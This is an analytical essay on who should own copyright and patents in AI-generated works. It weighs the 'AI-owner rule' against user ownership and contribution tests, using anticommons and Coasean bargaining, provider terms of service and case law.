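When anyone can use a resource, people may overuse it, as when too many farmers graze a common field. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) describes the opposite problem, in which so many people can exclude others that nobody uses the resource enough. Its best-known example is the empty shops of post-Soviet Moscow. Different bodies held the rights to sell, lease or occupy a shop, and a trader who could not get all of them to agree might set up a kiosk in the street outside.

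Jyh-An Lee applied the idea to copyright in a 2016 article, which Matulionyte and Lee cite when they argue that the costs of co-ownership make a copyright less valuable and leave the work underused. Lee (2017), in *Overlapping Rights in Different Business Models*, also blames the "multitude of rights and right holders" for the high cost of licensing. But he mainly criticizes a different division, in which one person holds the right to copy a work and another the right to perform it. The AI-owner rule would not prevent that, because an AI owner could still sell those rights separately.

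The cost of getting permission rises with the number of owners. Suppose a licence to use a song is worth 1,000 to a film company, and it costs 300 per owner to find them, negotiate and draw up a contract. With one owner, the company and the owner have a gain of 700 to share. With two owners the gain is 400, and with three it is 100. With four, getting permission costs 1,200, which is more than the licence is worth, so no deal is made, although everyone would have benefited if agreement had been free.

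Bargaining can prevent a deal with even fewer owners. If three owners know that each can block the licence, each may ask for a large part of the remaining 100. If each asks for 40, the company would lose 20 by agreeing. The company may also prefer another song, because one worth only 800 but with a single owner leaves a gain of 500, more than the better song leaves with two owners. Where the American rule applies and a non-exclusive licence is enough, the company needs only one owner's consent, and the gain stays at 700 however many owners there are.

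Caoui and Galasso tested whether divided ownership makes songs less likely to be used in films. They took 23,189 songs from the American Billboard charts of 1958 to 2021, identified the publishers that owned them, and checked which songs appeared in the 500 highest-earning films of each year from 2000 to 2021. The tenth of songs with the most divided ownership were about 25% less likely to have been in a film than the others, after allowing for genre, release year and chart success. Having more songwriters did not reduce a song's chances, so the obstacle seems to be the number of parties a producer has to negotiate with, as the anticommons argument predicts.

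The evidence is weaker for two owners. Caoui and Galasso found no significant drop outside the tenth of songs with the most divided ownership, and the average song in their sample had about two and a half publishers. A song owned by one developer and one user would probably fall outside the range where they saw an effect. But publishers license songs for a living, and a musician who needs permission from a large technology company may face much higher costs than a film producer who calls a publisher.

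AI-generated songs may also be unusually sensitive to such costs, because a film company can easily replace one by generating another. The penalty for divided ownership was larger where songs were easy to replace, such as pop songs in comedies, and was not statistically significant in documentaries about a particular band.

Not all economists accept the general worry. Daniel Spulber, cited by Caoui and Galasso, considers it excessive because it depends on particular assumptions about how people negotiate licences. Dividing rights can also be useful, since an author may want to sell film rights to one company and book rights to another. According to *Fragmentation in Copyright*, a 2011 note in the Harvard Law Review, the law lets owners freely split the rights that make up a copyright.

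### A musician using Google's Magenta

Matulionyte and Lee illustrate their claim with a musician who makes a song using Magenta, Google's research project on music and machine learning. If the musician and Google are co-owners, each might need the other's permission to license or transfer the rights. Under the AI-owner rule, Google would be the only owner and would not need the musician's permission.

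The table shows whose consent the law would require if no contract dealt with the song.

| Owner of the song | Musician releases it | Film company wants a non-exclusive licence | Film company wants an exclusive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the musician | UK: Google's; US: nobody's | UK: both; US: either | Both |
| Google alone | Google's | Google's | Google's |
| Musician alone | Nobody's | The musician's | The musician's |

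Under the AI-owner rule, the film company would need one fewer consent, in Britain for any licence and in the United States for an exclusive one. The rule would not help the musician, because in Britain she would need Google's permission either way, and in the United States she would lose her freedom as a co-owner to release the song without asking.

If the musician alone owned the song, the film company would spend the same on getting permission as under the AI-owner rule, and the musician would spend less. The saving therefore comes from having a single owner, whether or not that owner is Google. When the person most likely to use a work already owns it, the most common use needs no negotiation. This matters most for works of little value. If a song is worth 200 to the musician and getting permission costs 300, she will not release it under the AI-owner rule, even if she is certain that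 Google owns it.

### Several AI owners

Matulionyte and Lee's point about existing working relationships is somewhat persuasive when several companies own an AI system together. Two companies that build a music model can sign one agreement covering every song it makes, but a developer that shared ownership with its users would need terms with each of them.

Co-owners who regularly work together still face the cost of getting permission. Music publishers deal with each other all the time, and they could appoint one publisher to license a shared song for all of them, but Caoui and Galasso explain that such agreements are hard to reach. The publishers may disagree about who should be in charge, and some object to films with a particular rating or political message. Those that do sign often limit what the appointed publisher may license.

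After a group led by Sony bought EMI's music publishing business in 2012, songs that Sony and EMI had owned together needed fewer consents. Films used those songs more often, and the takeover's effect on songs the companies owned separately does not fully explain the increase. Getting permission from two publishers had apparently cost more than getting it from one, even though both were experienced.

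Shared ownership is a bigger problem when the co-owners are strangers. When an agent sends parts of a job to several companies' models, those companies could become co-owners without ever having dealt with each other. Matulionyte and Lee left open how often this would happen and gave no figures.

If three companies' models produced the lyrics, the melody and the mix of a track, the film company in the example above would gain only 100 from a licence. If the composer had also written a verse, the track would have a fourth owner and there would be no deal. The film company could avoid needing permission for the words by using the tune without them, but it would still need permission for the mix, which it could not separate from the music.

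A contribution test might lead to the same three companies, but it could also find that none of them contributed enough to this track. The AI-owner rule disregards contributions, so every company whose model produced part of the output has a claim, even if its model only corrected the punctuation. Under a rule that favoured the user, the number of models would make no difference.

A legislature could simplify ownership by giving the whole work to the owner of the last model in the chain, but if that model only adjusted a song's volume, its owner would own the entire song. Giving the work to the owner of the most important model would require someone to decide which model that was. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025) finds a similar difficulty when it traces responsibility for infringement along what it calls the generative-AI supply chain, and it does not give a definitive answer about who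 should be liable.

Heller advised policymakers to consider what each owner's bundle of rights contains, and not only whether the rights are clear. If a chain of models produces a track, the law could be perfectly clear that one company owns the lyrics, another the melody and a third the mix, and the track could still be too expensive to license.

Standing permissions can prevent this outcome. Large open-source programs may have hundreds of copyright holders, and people can use the programs because the contributors have already licensed their code to everyone. AI companies can do something similar by assigning outputs to customers in their terms of service. But the more the saving depends on such terms, the less of it comes from the AI-owner rule itself.

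### When the user is also an author

The rule can also create shared ownership where there is none today. Ginsburg and Budiardjo discuss A.I. Duet, a Google program that answers a user's melody with an accompaniment. They regard the melody as the user's own creation and suggest that the accompaniment may have no author. If so, anyone may use the accompaniment, and a film company that wants the whole duet needs only the user's consent.

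Under the AI-owner rule, Google would own the accompaniment. Google and the user would not be joint owners in the strict sense, because each would own a separate part, but a film company would need permission from both. Their only earlier connection would be that the user had used Google's website. People who sell creative work often revise or add to what an AI system gives them, so cases like this may be common.

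A legislature could avoid splitting ownership of the duet by giving the accompaniment to the user whenever she is the author of the melody. But somebody would have to check whether the melody was original, and if it wasn't, the accompaniment would go to Google. The legislature could instead give Google the melody as well, which would override the rights of a human author.

In *Rearden v. Walt Disney* (2018), Rearden asked a federal court in California for something close to that second solution. It claimed to own a program that records the movements of an actor's face frame by frame, and alleged that Disney and other studios had used the program without permission in *Beauty and the Beast*, *Deadpool* and a *Terminator* film. Rearden argued that it was the author of the resulting footage because the program had performed almost all the operations that produced it. The court did not find it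 plausible that the program had made the footage without a substantial contribution from the actors or directors. The program was not a generative model, but a rule that ignored human contributions to the output of such tools would have given Rearden the footage of the actors' faces in *Beauty and the Beast*, and Disney would have needed Rearden's consent to release the film.

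## Changing the default by contract

A studio that wants to own its songs despite the AI-owner rule can ask the developer to assign them. Matulionyte and Lee use this possibility to answer most objections to their rule. In their view, an ideal default suits most parties, and the rest can replace it by contract at little cost. This standard is reasonable, but whether the AI-owner rule meets it depends on what developers and users want and how often contracts fail.

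### Why the first owner might not matter

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the law's choice of first owner may make little difference to who ends up with a right. If the law is clear about who owns the right first, and people can bargain at no cost and know all the relevant facts, whoever values the right most will buy or keep it.

Schuster explains the argument with a railway whose trains throw sparks onto a farm. The farmer earns $1,500 a day when no trains run, and each train burns $200 worth of crops. The railway makes the most money by running seven trains a day, which earn it $1,350 and leave the farmer with $100. Four trains would earn the railway $900 and leave the farmer with $700, so together they would make $1,600 instead of $1,450.

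If the railway may burn the crops without paying, the farmer can offer it between $451 and $599 to cut back to four trains, and both will be better off. If the railway has to pay for the damage, it runs four trains anyway, because that leaves it with $100, more than any other number would. The law affects how the two share the money, but not how many trains run.

Suppose a song is worth $1,000 to the studio and $100 to the developer, which could only sell it to someone else. If users own their output, the studio keeps the song. Under the AI-owner rule, the studio buys it for between $100 and $1,000. The studio ends up with the song either way, but the AI-owner rule leaves the developer richer. A developer that expected such payments might charge less for subscriptions, which would return some of the money.

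A studio that negotiates before making the song can go to another developer if it dislikes the terms. Once the song exists, only one developer can sell it, so the price will probably be closer to $1,000.

Coase recognized that bargaining always takes time or money. Schuster concludes from this that the law should give a right to the party that would otherwise buy it, so that nobody has to bargain, and should keep the number of parties small where bargaining is unavoidable.

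### Two ways to choose a default

One theory is that the legal default should be the rule most parties would have chosen, because they then save the cost of writing it into a contract. Matulionyte and Lee's description of an ideal default follows this theory.

In 1989 the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued instead that the law should sometimes choose a rule that the better-informed party will dislike, so that this party has to raise the subject. Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The English court refused to make the carrier pay the lost profits, because the carrier could not have expected them from what it knew. This rule gives a customer with more at stake a reason to tell the carrier, which can then take more care or charge more.

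For an online AI service, the developer is usually the better-informed party. Its lawyers wrote the terms, and it makes the same deal with every subscriber, while a composer who uses the service for an afternoon probably assumes that they own the song. If users own their output by default, a developer that wants the songs has to claim them in its terms, where customers and journalists can see the claim, whereas under the AI-owner rule it gets the songs even if its terms don't mention ownership.

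A defender of the rule could reply that the studio has its own information about how much it expects to earn from the song. The AI-owner rule would make the studio reveal this when it asked for the rights, as *Hadley* encourages the miller to disclose his potential losses. But the carrier can use the miller's information to take better care of the shaft, while a developer would generate the song in much the same way whatever the studio planned to do with it. The developer would mostly use the information to raise its price.

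### The case for the user

Pamela Samuelson, an American law professor, argued for user ownership in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986). According to Schuster, she chose the user as the party most responsible for meeting the requirements for copyright.

Samuelson gives more practical reasons in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. The user has the output, has discovered that it might be worth something, and is generally in the best position to exploit it. The user often has to edit or rearrange it before it is ready to sell, so if anyone needs the incentive of a copyright, the user does. She adds that the user has already paid for the software. That reason doesn't apply to users of free services, but the others do.

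Andrew Wu argued in 1997 that if neither the user nor the programmer qualified as an author, a court should give the copyright in the work to the owner of the program's copyright. His proposal is close to the AI-owner rule and came 25 years before Matulionyte and Lee's article.

Schuster reached Samuelson's conclusion for patents by asking who would buy them if they were for sale. A patent can keep competitors out of a market or stop them from patenting something the holder needs. It can reassure investors, and it gives the holder something to trade when a rival threatens to sue. A company gets these benefits only if it does business in the field. Any owner can collect licence fees, but a company in the field has an advantage in licensing because it knows the technology.

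The companies that do business in the field where an AI system is applied are usually its users, not its developer. General Electric has used programs that evolve designs by trial and error to develop jet engines, and Hitachi has used them for high-speed trains. IBM supplied its Watson system for use in law and medicine but had not opened a law office or a hospital. If a patent is worth $100 to a manufacturer and costs $1 to transfer, giving it to the developer first wastes $1. If the transfer costs more than the two companies would gain, the patent stays with a developer that has little use for it.

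The AI-owner rule would also give rights to companies that would have trouble noticing them. A developer would need experts to work out which of its customers' results were worth patenting. It would also have to monitor customers' patent applications, since a customer with a valuable invention could name an employee as the inventor and not disclose the AI's role. Copyright has the same problem. Samuelson expects that officials and judges generally won't be able to tell AI output from human work, so a composer could claim to have written an AI-generated song and the developer might never find out.

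Schuster considered whether a user default would lead developers to do the inventing themselves. He thought they seldom would, because they would have to hire experts in each industry, and Coase had also argued that a firm does a job itself only when that costs less than contracting it out. This prediction looks less reliable now. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and a capable model can supply some of the expertise that Schuster expected developers to buy. But a developer that uses its own system is also a user, so the user default would give it the patents anyway.

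The user default fails in some cases. The players of Nova's pool game had no plans for the screens they generated, but the company that made the game did. Matulionyte and Lee note that users' interests vary, and that a user who needs an output could get a licence from a more legitimate owner. Both points are true, but a default only has to suit most deals, and a good default avoids transaction costs such as negotiating a licence.

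### What each default might cost

To compare these costs with hypothetical figures, suppose developers and users make 10,000 deals, and in 90% of them the parties would prefer the user to own the output. Writing a different arrangement into a contract costs $50. Under a contribution test, 0.5% of deals end in a dispute, each costing $200,000.

| Default | What the parties pay for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
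| AI owner | 9,000 contracts | $450,000 |
| User | 1,000 contracts | $50,000 |
| Contribution test, nobody contracts | 50 disputes | $10,000,000 |
| Contribution test, everybody contracts | 10,000 contracts | $500,000 |

The contribution test is by far the most expensive rule if nobody makes a contract. Three disputes in 10,000 deals would be enough to make it cost more than the AI-owner rule. This result holds over a wide range of figures and is the best support for Matulionyte and Lee's claim about transaction costs.

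But the user default is just as certain and costs a ninth as much as the AI-owner rule. This comparison does not depend on the $50 or on the cost of disputes. The AI-owner rule is cheaper only if the parties to more than half of the deals would choose it.

The $10 million also overstates the case against a contribution test, as the table's last row shows. On these figures each deal carries an expected dispute cost of $1,000, so well-informed parties would spend $50 to avoid it, and the total would be only slightly higher than under the AI-owner rule. The large saving from a clear rule comes from people who don't make contracts. Few of them would spend $200,000 fighting over a song, and many would give up.

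For mass-market services, $50 is much too high. If a lawyer charges $10,000 to draft a clause that covers a million subscribers, the cost is one cent per subscriber. A developer willing to let its users own their output can therefore reverse the AI-owner rule at almost no cost.

### What providers put in their terms

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover individual users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. As between the user and OpenAI, the user owns the output as far as the law permits, and OpenAI assigns to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any". Companies get the same assignment under OpenAI's *Business terms*. OpenAI also told the UK government that it does not claim copyright in its models' output.

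Because of the words "if any", OpenAI does not have to decide whether it has any rights to assign. In the United States it often has none, because purely AI-generated works have no copyright there. Similarly, owning an AI system does not make anyone an inventor.

The user's ownership has limits. OpenAI may use the output to develop its services, though users can opt out of model training on their content. Users may not use the output to build competing models or present it as human work. The assignment does not cover anything that a third party's service contributed, which could matter if an assistant uses several companies' models to make a song.

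Other companies have used similar terms. In 2025 Anthropic assigned its rights in outputs to its customers, though consumers got the assignment only if they complied with its terms. In its 2024 terms, Google promised only not to claim ownership of original content that its services generate. Cerebras, which runs other companies' models on its own chips, claims no ownership either, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Terms of Use (ROW)*, a page that compares providers' terms. But Cerebras leaves ownership of the output to the model supplier's terms, so its customers have to read a second contract.

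Companies have sometimes kept ownership of the output of customers who did not pay. In 2022 the image generator Midjourney told free users that they did not own their images and gave them a non-commercial licence. It later required businesses with revenue above $1 million a year to buy one of its more expensive plans to own their images. In 2024 the song generator Suno kept ownership of songs made on its free plan and assigned songs made on paid plans to the subscribers who made them. These terms are some evidence for Abbott's prediction that customers would pay more to own the output than to leave it with the AI owner. They also suggest that the 90% figure would be too high for free services.

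These terms show that developers of general-purpose services seldom want to own what paying customers make. They are weaker evidence of what developers would do if the output had a secure copyright, because developers lose little by giving away a right that may not exist. OpenAI's UK terms are more informative, because OpenAI assigns its rights there too, even though British law may already protect computer-generated works.

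### OpenAI's proposal to share in discoveries

In January 2026 it briefly seemed that OpenAI might change its approach. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that the company had moved from subscriptions to charging by use, and then to advertising and commerce. She expected new business models as AI moved into scientific research, drug discovery, energy and finance. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" would let OpenAI share in the value created, she wrote.

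Some reports took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of its users' discoveries. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this on X. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said Friar was referring to large organisations' interest in licensing or partnerships based on intellectual property. He added that OpenAI was not doing this yet, and that any future deal would be a separate agreement with a particular company and would not affect individual users.

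Two weeks later, on 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a narrower form of the idea. He told a conference in San Francisco that the company might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" from the resulting discoveries. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. Altman compared the role to that of an investor, because he expected scientific discovery with AI to need a lot of capital.

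In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) predicted that drug companies would refuse OpenAI's offer, which he compared to giving Stephen King free use of Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. AI can suggest many drug candidates, which do better than others in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. The main obstacles are the cost and failure rate of clinical trials, which drug companies pay for.

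Comparing AI with Word understates what AI contributes, since Word does not suggest plots. But Albergotti's point about trials fits Schuster's argument. A drug candidate is worth most to the company that can test and sell it, and that company is the user of the AI.

The episode also shows how the default affects bargaining. OpenAI's terms give the output to the customer, so OpenAI had to offer free access in return for a royalty, and a drug company can decline and keep paying the normal price. If the law gave the output to OpenAI and its terms didn't assign it to the customer, the drug company would have to ask for the rights. Two large companies with lawyers could probably reach the same agreement either way, but a small laboratory that hadn't read the terms might not learn that OpenAI owned the output until it applied for a patent.

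### Whether owners need the output before they will give access

Abbott argued that AI owners would be more willing to let others use their systems if they owned the results, and gave IBM's Watson as an example. IBM built Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later made it available to software companies, whose services used it for financial planning, cancer treatment plans and travel advice. Matulionyte and Lee go further, saying that IBM arguably would not have given users access if it could not have claimed the output.

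OpenAI assigns output to its customers, yet Friar reports that its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, in step with its computing capacity. She thinks more computing power would have brought in customers faster, and does not mention missing rights in the output. Developers will therefore give access to their systems without owning the output.

A weaker version of the claim may still be right. Owning the output might persuade developers to charge less, or to open up systems they now keep for themselves. The most plausible cases are specialised systems whose individual results are very valuable, such as a model that designs drugs. But the developer of such a system can negotiate with each of its few customers, as Altman proposed, and doesn't need a default that also covers everyday uses such as writing birthday poems.

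Garry Gabison, a lecturer in law and economics, compares self-improving AI systems to patented seeds in *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?* In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court stopped a farmer from using harvested soybeans to grow further crops of Monsanto's patented variety. If buyers could freely reproduce a patented seed, the patent would lose most of its value after the first sale. Similarly, a developer that gave customers access to an AI system that could produce improved versions of itself would end up competing with them. The developer might then charge so much for the first copy that few people could buy it.

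Developers already use contracts to stop users from building competing models with their systems' output, as OpenAI does. They can do this without owning the songs and recipes that make up most of that output. The ban does not bind an outsider who collects output that other people have posted online, but a developer that owned the copyright in that output might be able to sue. This is an advantage of the AI-owner rule for developers, though it concerns competition between AI companies more than access for users. A legislature could address such collection directly, without changing who owns everything else.

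Gabison also notes that the incentive argument applies to every party, since giving the rights to one makes the others less willing to take part. He doubts that theory can show which choice does the least harm. IBM might be less willing to offer Watson if customers owned the inventions, but customers might be less willing to use it if IBM owned them.

### Users who cannot negotiate

Matulionyte and Lee rely on competition to protect ordinary users, who have to accept a platform's standard terms. If a musician spent hours getting Magenta to produce a song and then found that she could not use it as she planned, she could go to another provider.

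Competition puts little pressure on ownership clauses because few customers compare them. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. Someone choosing a music generator will listen to samples and look at the price. She will start to care who owns her songs only after she has made one she values, and switching to a competitor will not give her the rights to that song.

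The market for the most capable models is also concentrated in a few companies, and many smaller services are built on their models. If the main suppliers all kept ownership of their customers' output, a dissatisfied customer would have to use a weaker model or run one herself. Open models that people can download reduce this risk.

So far the main suppliers have offered favourable terms to paying customers despite the market's concentration. Matulionyte and Lee could fairly count this as support for their prediction, but it may also reflect how little the rights are worth today. If copyright did exist in the output and the AI-owner rule applied, suppliers would be giving up something valuable by assigning it, and they might be less generous.

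Consumer law protects users better when they own their output by default. Courts in the EU can strike out unfair standard terms in consumer contracts, and British courts have similar powers. A provider that wants to own the output then has to write a term, which a court can review. Under the AI-owner rule the provider needs no term, and the EU's directive on unfair terms generally does not cover terms that merely repeat a statutory default, so a consumer would have little to challenge.

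### Liability as a reason to give output away

A developer may not want to own what its users make. Matulionyte and Lee mention that a developer could assign the output to avoid any responsibilities ownership might bring, and Shtefan makes a similar point about Ukraine's special right. If a song copies a protected recording or an article libels someone, the developer would prefer to be the supplier of the tool rather than the owner of the work.

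Assigning the copyright gives a developer only limited protection against infringement claims. Copying or distributing a protected work without permission infringes copyright, whether or not the infringer owns the result. If a developer's model reproduced most of a protected recording on the developer's servers, the developer could still be liable after assigning the resulting song to the composer.

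Companies therefore allocate this risk in separate clauses. OpenAI's European terms make users responsible for their content and require organisations to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over their use of the service. By contrast, in its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, OpenAI promises customers who build products on its models through its programming interface that it will cover claims that their use or distribution of output infringes someone's intellectual property. There are exceptions, including for some customers who knew or should have known of a problem.

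All of these customers own their output as between them and OpenAI, but only some of them carry the risk of infringement claims. Avoiding liability may still help to explain why developers prefer to assign output. This is another difficulty for the AI-owner rule, because a developer that wanted no connection with its users' work would own all of it until a contract transferred it.

### Where the default still decides who owns the output

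Even if every major provider assigns output to its users, those contracts will leave the ownership of some works unsettled. OpenAI's terms settle ownership only between OpenAI and its customer. They do not determine whether a studio or its freelance composer owns a song, or what a consultant who customised the model may claim.

Some assignments will also be defective. Both American and British law require an assignment of copyright to be in writing and signed by or for the person giving up the right. Under the AI-owner rule, that is the developer, which publishes its terms online but doesn't usually sign a copy for each customer. A court might well accept the published terms. A bare promise not to claim ownership, like Google's, is riskier for users. It would stop Google from suing the composer, but Google would keep the copyright, and the composer might be unable to sue anyone who copied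 the song.

The wording of an assignment clause can also decide who owns the work. In *Stanford v. Roche*, a dispute over a method for measuring HIV, a researcher had promised in writing to assign future inventions to Stanford University. He later signed an agreement that "hereby" assigned them to a company. The federal appeals court held in 2009 that the company's agreement took effect first, because Stanford had only a promise. OpenAI's terms use "hereby", but a small AI company that copied its terms from an older software licence might not.

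Apps that run on another company's model add another step. Under its business terms, OpenAI assigns the output to its direct customer, which may be the company behind a songwriting app. Under the AI-owner rule, the song would pass from OpenAI to the app company, and then to the composer if the app's terms also assigned it. Otherwise, the app company would own the song. Under a user default, the composer could own it from the start if the law made clear that the composer, not the app company, was the user.

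Providers can also change their terms. OpenAI gives European users at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, and the changes apply only to the future, so a composer should still own the songs already made. But if a provider deleted its assignment clause while the composer was halfway through an album, the AI-owner rule would give the provider the later songs even if its terms did not claim them, and the composer would own only the earlier ones.

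If the developer goes bankrupt, songs that the studio owns are unaffected, but songs that it licenses from the developer are part of the developer's assets, and whoever winds up the company can sell them. American bankruptcy law lets many licensees keep using a copyright or patent, but if the studio's license is non-exclusive, the buyer could also license the songs to the studio's competitors.

Schuster fears that developers holding patents they cannot use would sell them cheaply to patent trolls, companies that buy patents to demand money from businesses that use the technology. He mentions one that bought a patent at a bankruptcy auction in 2003 and then sent infringement letters to many large companies, apparently without trying to use the technology itself. Under the AI-owner rule, a failed AI company's assets could include the patents on everything its customers had invented with its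 system, except where they had obtained assignments.

Contracts generally do not bind outsiders, who may include other customers of the same provider. OpenAI warns that other people may receive similar output, and its assignment to one user does not cover their output. Suppose one model gives two studios nearly the same melody. Under the AI-owner rule, the developer would initially own both copyrights. If it had already assigned the melody to the first studio, a court might have to decide whether the developer had any rights left to assign to the second.

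Other outsiders buy output without dealing with the AI owner. In *Design Data v. Unigate Enterprise* (2017), described in Samuelson's column, Unigate hired a Chinese company to produce drawings and models of steel building parts and sold them to its clients. Design Data claimed rights in the drawings, alleging that the contractor had used an infringing copy of its design software. A US appeals court held that importing and selling the drawings and models did not infringe Design Data's copyright, because infringement would have required them to contain expression from the program itself.

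The software was not generative AI, and the engineers' own choices may have shaped the drawings. But if a model had produced them from a list of requirements, the AI-owner rule would have made Design Data their owner. Unigate could then have been liable for selling drawings it had paid for, and its contract with the Chinese company would have been no defence.

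## Keeping AI output out of the public domain

A contract can transfer the rights in a song only if somebody already holds them. Under a contribution test there may be no such person, because the developer and the user may each have contributed too little. Matulionyte and Lee see this as a reason to prefer their own rule, under which the system's owner would own the song however little anyone contributed. But this is an advantage only if a song to which nobody contributed enough ought to have an owner.

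### How an output ends up with no owner

Ginsburg and Budiardjo explain most fully how this happens under American law. They argue that an author must both conceive the work, by forming a detailed creative plan and not just a general idea, and execute it, by controlling the process that turns the plan into something people can see or hear. In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, the prince orders a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep, but he is not the author of the drawing because he supplied only an idea and the pilot made all the choices.

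When a model makes a song, one person may conceive it while another controls how it is executed. The developer controls how the model turns a prompt into music, but cannot plan a particular song without knowing what the composer will ask for. The composer may have a detailed plan, but has no influence over how the model carries it out. Joint authorship does not solve this problem, because the developer and the composer never worked together on the song.

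Ginsburg and Budiardjo apply this reasoning to machine translation. The programmers do not know what text a user will paste in, and the user does not influence how the software translates it, so the translation may have no author, however good it is. Ginsburg and Budiardjo reach the same conclusion about the playlists that the music service Pandora builds from a listener's preferences.

If the user can only press a button or choose from a few settings, the designer can anticipate the results and is their author. A user who controls how the machine works, as a photographer controls a camera, is the author. Many outputs fall between these cases, and people disagree about how many. Law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2018) wrote in a blog post about the article that she would probably treat works as authorless more readily than Ginsburg and Budiardjo do.

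They also rejected the idea that whoever gives a machine a command is the author of the result, since a person who asks a poet for a poem about the moon is not the poem's author.

Some contribution tests give nearly every AI-generated work an owner. Section 9(3) of the British statute, for example, assigns a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it, and there is nearly always such a person. Works can go unowned where the law requires a human author, as in the United States, the EU and China. In the Chinese case *Feilin*, the court found that nobody owned the database report.

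In those countries the AI-owner rule cannot fill the gap by itself. The song has no owner because it has no copyright. *Can Output Produced Autonomously by AI Systems Enjoy Copyright Protection* (O'Callaghan, 2023) describes such output as going "straight into the public domain". A legislature would first have to grant a right in works without a human author. Any fixed rule would then supply an owner, whether it favoured the developer or the user. The AI-owner rule might still leave some outputs without an owner, because some open models may have no owner.

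Matulionyte and Lee assume that protection is desirable, so the argument for granting the right has to come from other writers. They list Ginsburg and Budiardjo among those who think copyright would encourage better AI, but Ginsburg and Budiardjo's article does not argue this, and it warns against assuming that authorless output needs protection.

### The case for a right

Abbott first argues that copyright in AI output would encourage people to develop creative AI by making it worth more. Ginsburg and Budiardjo think developers may already have enough incentive, because they can hold copyright or patents in the software, patents on specialised machinery and rights in the data. Customers also pay developers for access.

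Abbott's second argument is that limiting copyright to human work is wasteful, because a company that needs copyright has to hire a person even when an AI system would do the job better. Suppose an advertiser wants a jingle that is worth $800 if competitors cannot use it and almost nothing otherwise. A composer charges $500, an AI system costs $1, and the two jingles would be equally good. If only the composer's jingle can have copyright, the advertiser hires the composer and gains $300. If both can, it uses the AI system, spends $499 less and gains $799.

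This waste grows as AI improves. Guadamuz (2026), in *The future of the creative industries and AI*, judges that AI can now produce acceptable art, design, narration, code, music and video. However, the advertiser could pay the composer much less than $500 to rework an AI draft and get copyright in the composer's contributions. The waste therefore depends on how much human work the law requires for copyright.

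Abbott also argues that denying copyright to AI output encourages people to lie about who made it. Anyone with a valuable AI-generated work can register it in their own name, which he thinks diminishes the achievements of people who create their own work. He would name the AI as the author instead.

But the AI-owner rule could make lying about AI use more attractive. At present, a composer who admits that a model wrote a song loses the chance of copyright but can still release it. Under the AI-owner rule, the same admission would give the copyright to the developer, and the composer would need the developer's permission to release the song unless a contract already allowed it. If users owned their AI output on the same terms as human work, the composer would have nothing to gain by lying.

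### Software written by AI

The largest commercial stake may be in software. Companies license programs under copyright, and Guadamuz (2026) points out in *AI has no copyright* that mergers, valuations and funding rounds also depend on it. Open-source software depends on it too, because copyright makes its licence conditions enforceable.

Guadamuz collected figures on how much code AI now writes. In early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI had generated between 20% and 30% of the code in the company's repositories, according to CNBC. According to TechSpot, Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman claimed AI writes about 80% of his company's code.

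Those three companies sell AI coding tools, so their figures may not be typical. Guadamuz also cites a 2026 survey by New Relic, a software monitoring company, in which two-thirds of technology leaders said they used AI to write or restructure a significant amount of code. According to a newsletter from DX, which studies programmers' productivity, AI writes around half of new code. Another study found that 92.6% of developers use an AI assistant at least once a month, but as Guadamuz notes, an assistant may help without writing the code.

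If purely AI-generated code has no copyright, a competitor that obtains it can copy it. Guadamuz thinks the two obvious outcomes are that much software goes unprotected or that the law changes. He also raises the possibility that existing law is adequate, and notes that the best-known refusals of copyright all come from the United States.

The figures cannot show which of these is right, because they measure how much code AI produces but not what programmers contributed to it. A programmer may have designed the structure, rejected several versions and rewritten parts, and American law can protect those contributions. The unprotected part might then be individual functions that a competitor could copy from the program. Many companies also run their software on their own servers and never publish the source code, so competitors have no code to copy.

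Even if the industry needs a new right, it has little reason to want the AI-owner rule. Google would own the code its models write, but a bank whose programmers use another company's coding assistant would own none of the purely AI-generated code unless its contract gave it ownership. If that were half of its new code, the bank would depend on the assistant's terms for the right to modify its own systems.

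### The case against a right

Copyright lets the owner of a work charge for it, so some people who would have used it go without. Lawmakers accept this loss because many works would not exist without copyright. That reason is weaker if a work costs almost nothing to make.

Suppose 100 video makers want to use the same piece of background music. It is worth $1 to the first, $2 to the second, and so on up to $100. If they can copy it freely, all of them use it and together gain $5,050. If a company owns it and charges everyone the same price, the company earns the most by charging about $50. At $50, 51 people buy it and the company collects $2,550. The other 49 go without the music, which would have been worth $1,225 to them in total.

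If a musician needs $2,000 to write the piece, the $1,225 loss from copyright is worth accepting, because nobody would pay for the writing without it. Copyright lets the musician cover the cost and leaves everyone together $1,825 better off. But if an AI system can make the piece for ten cents, one of the video makers will have it made even without copyright, so copyright would cause the $1,225 loss without being needed to get the piece made.

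The loss would often be smaller in practice. If the video makers can each generate a similar piece for ten cents, nobody will pay $50 for this one. The right then does little harm but is also worth little to its owner. The harm is greater where people need one particular output, such as a tune that audiences already know or code that other programs have to work with.

The AI-owner rule would add to that harm by concentrating ownership. The developer of a popular music service would own every song its subscribers made, except those it had assigned to them. It could hold copyright in many millions of melodies. A human songwriter who had heard one of them and later wrote something similar could face an infringement claim.

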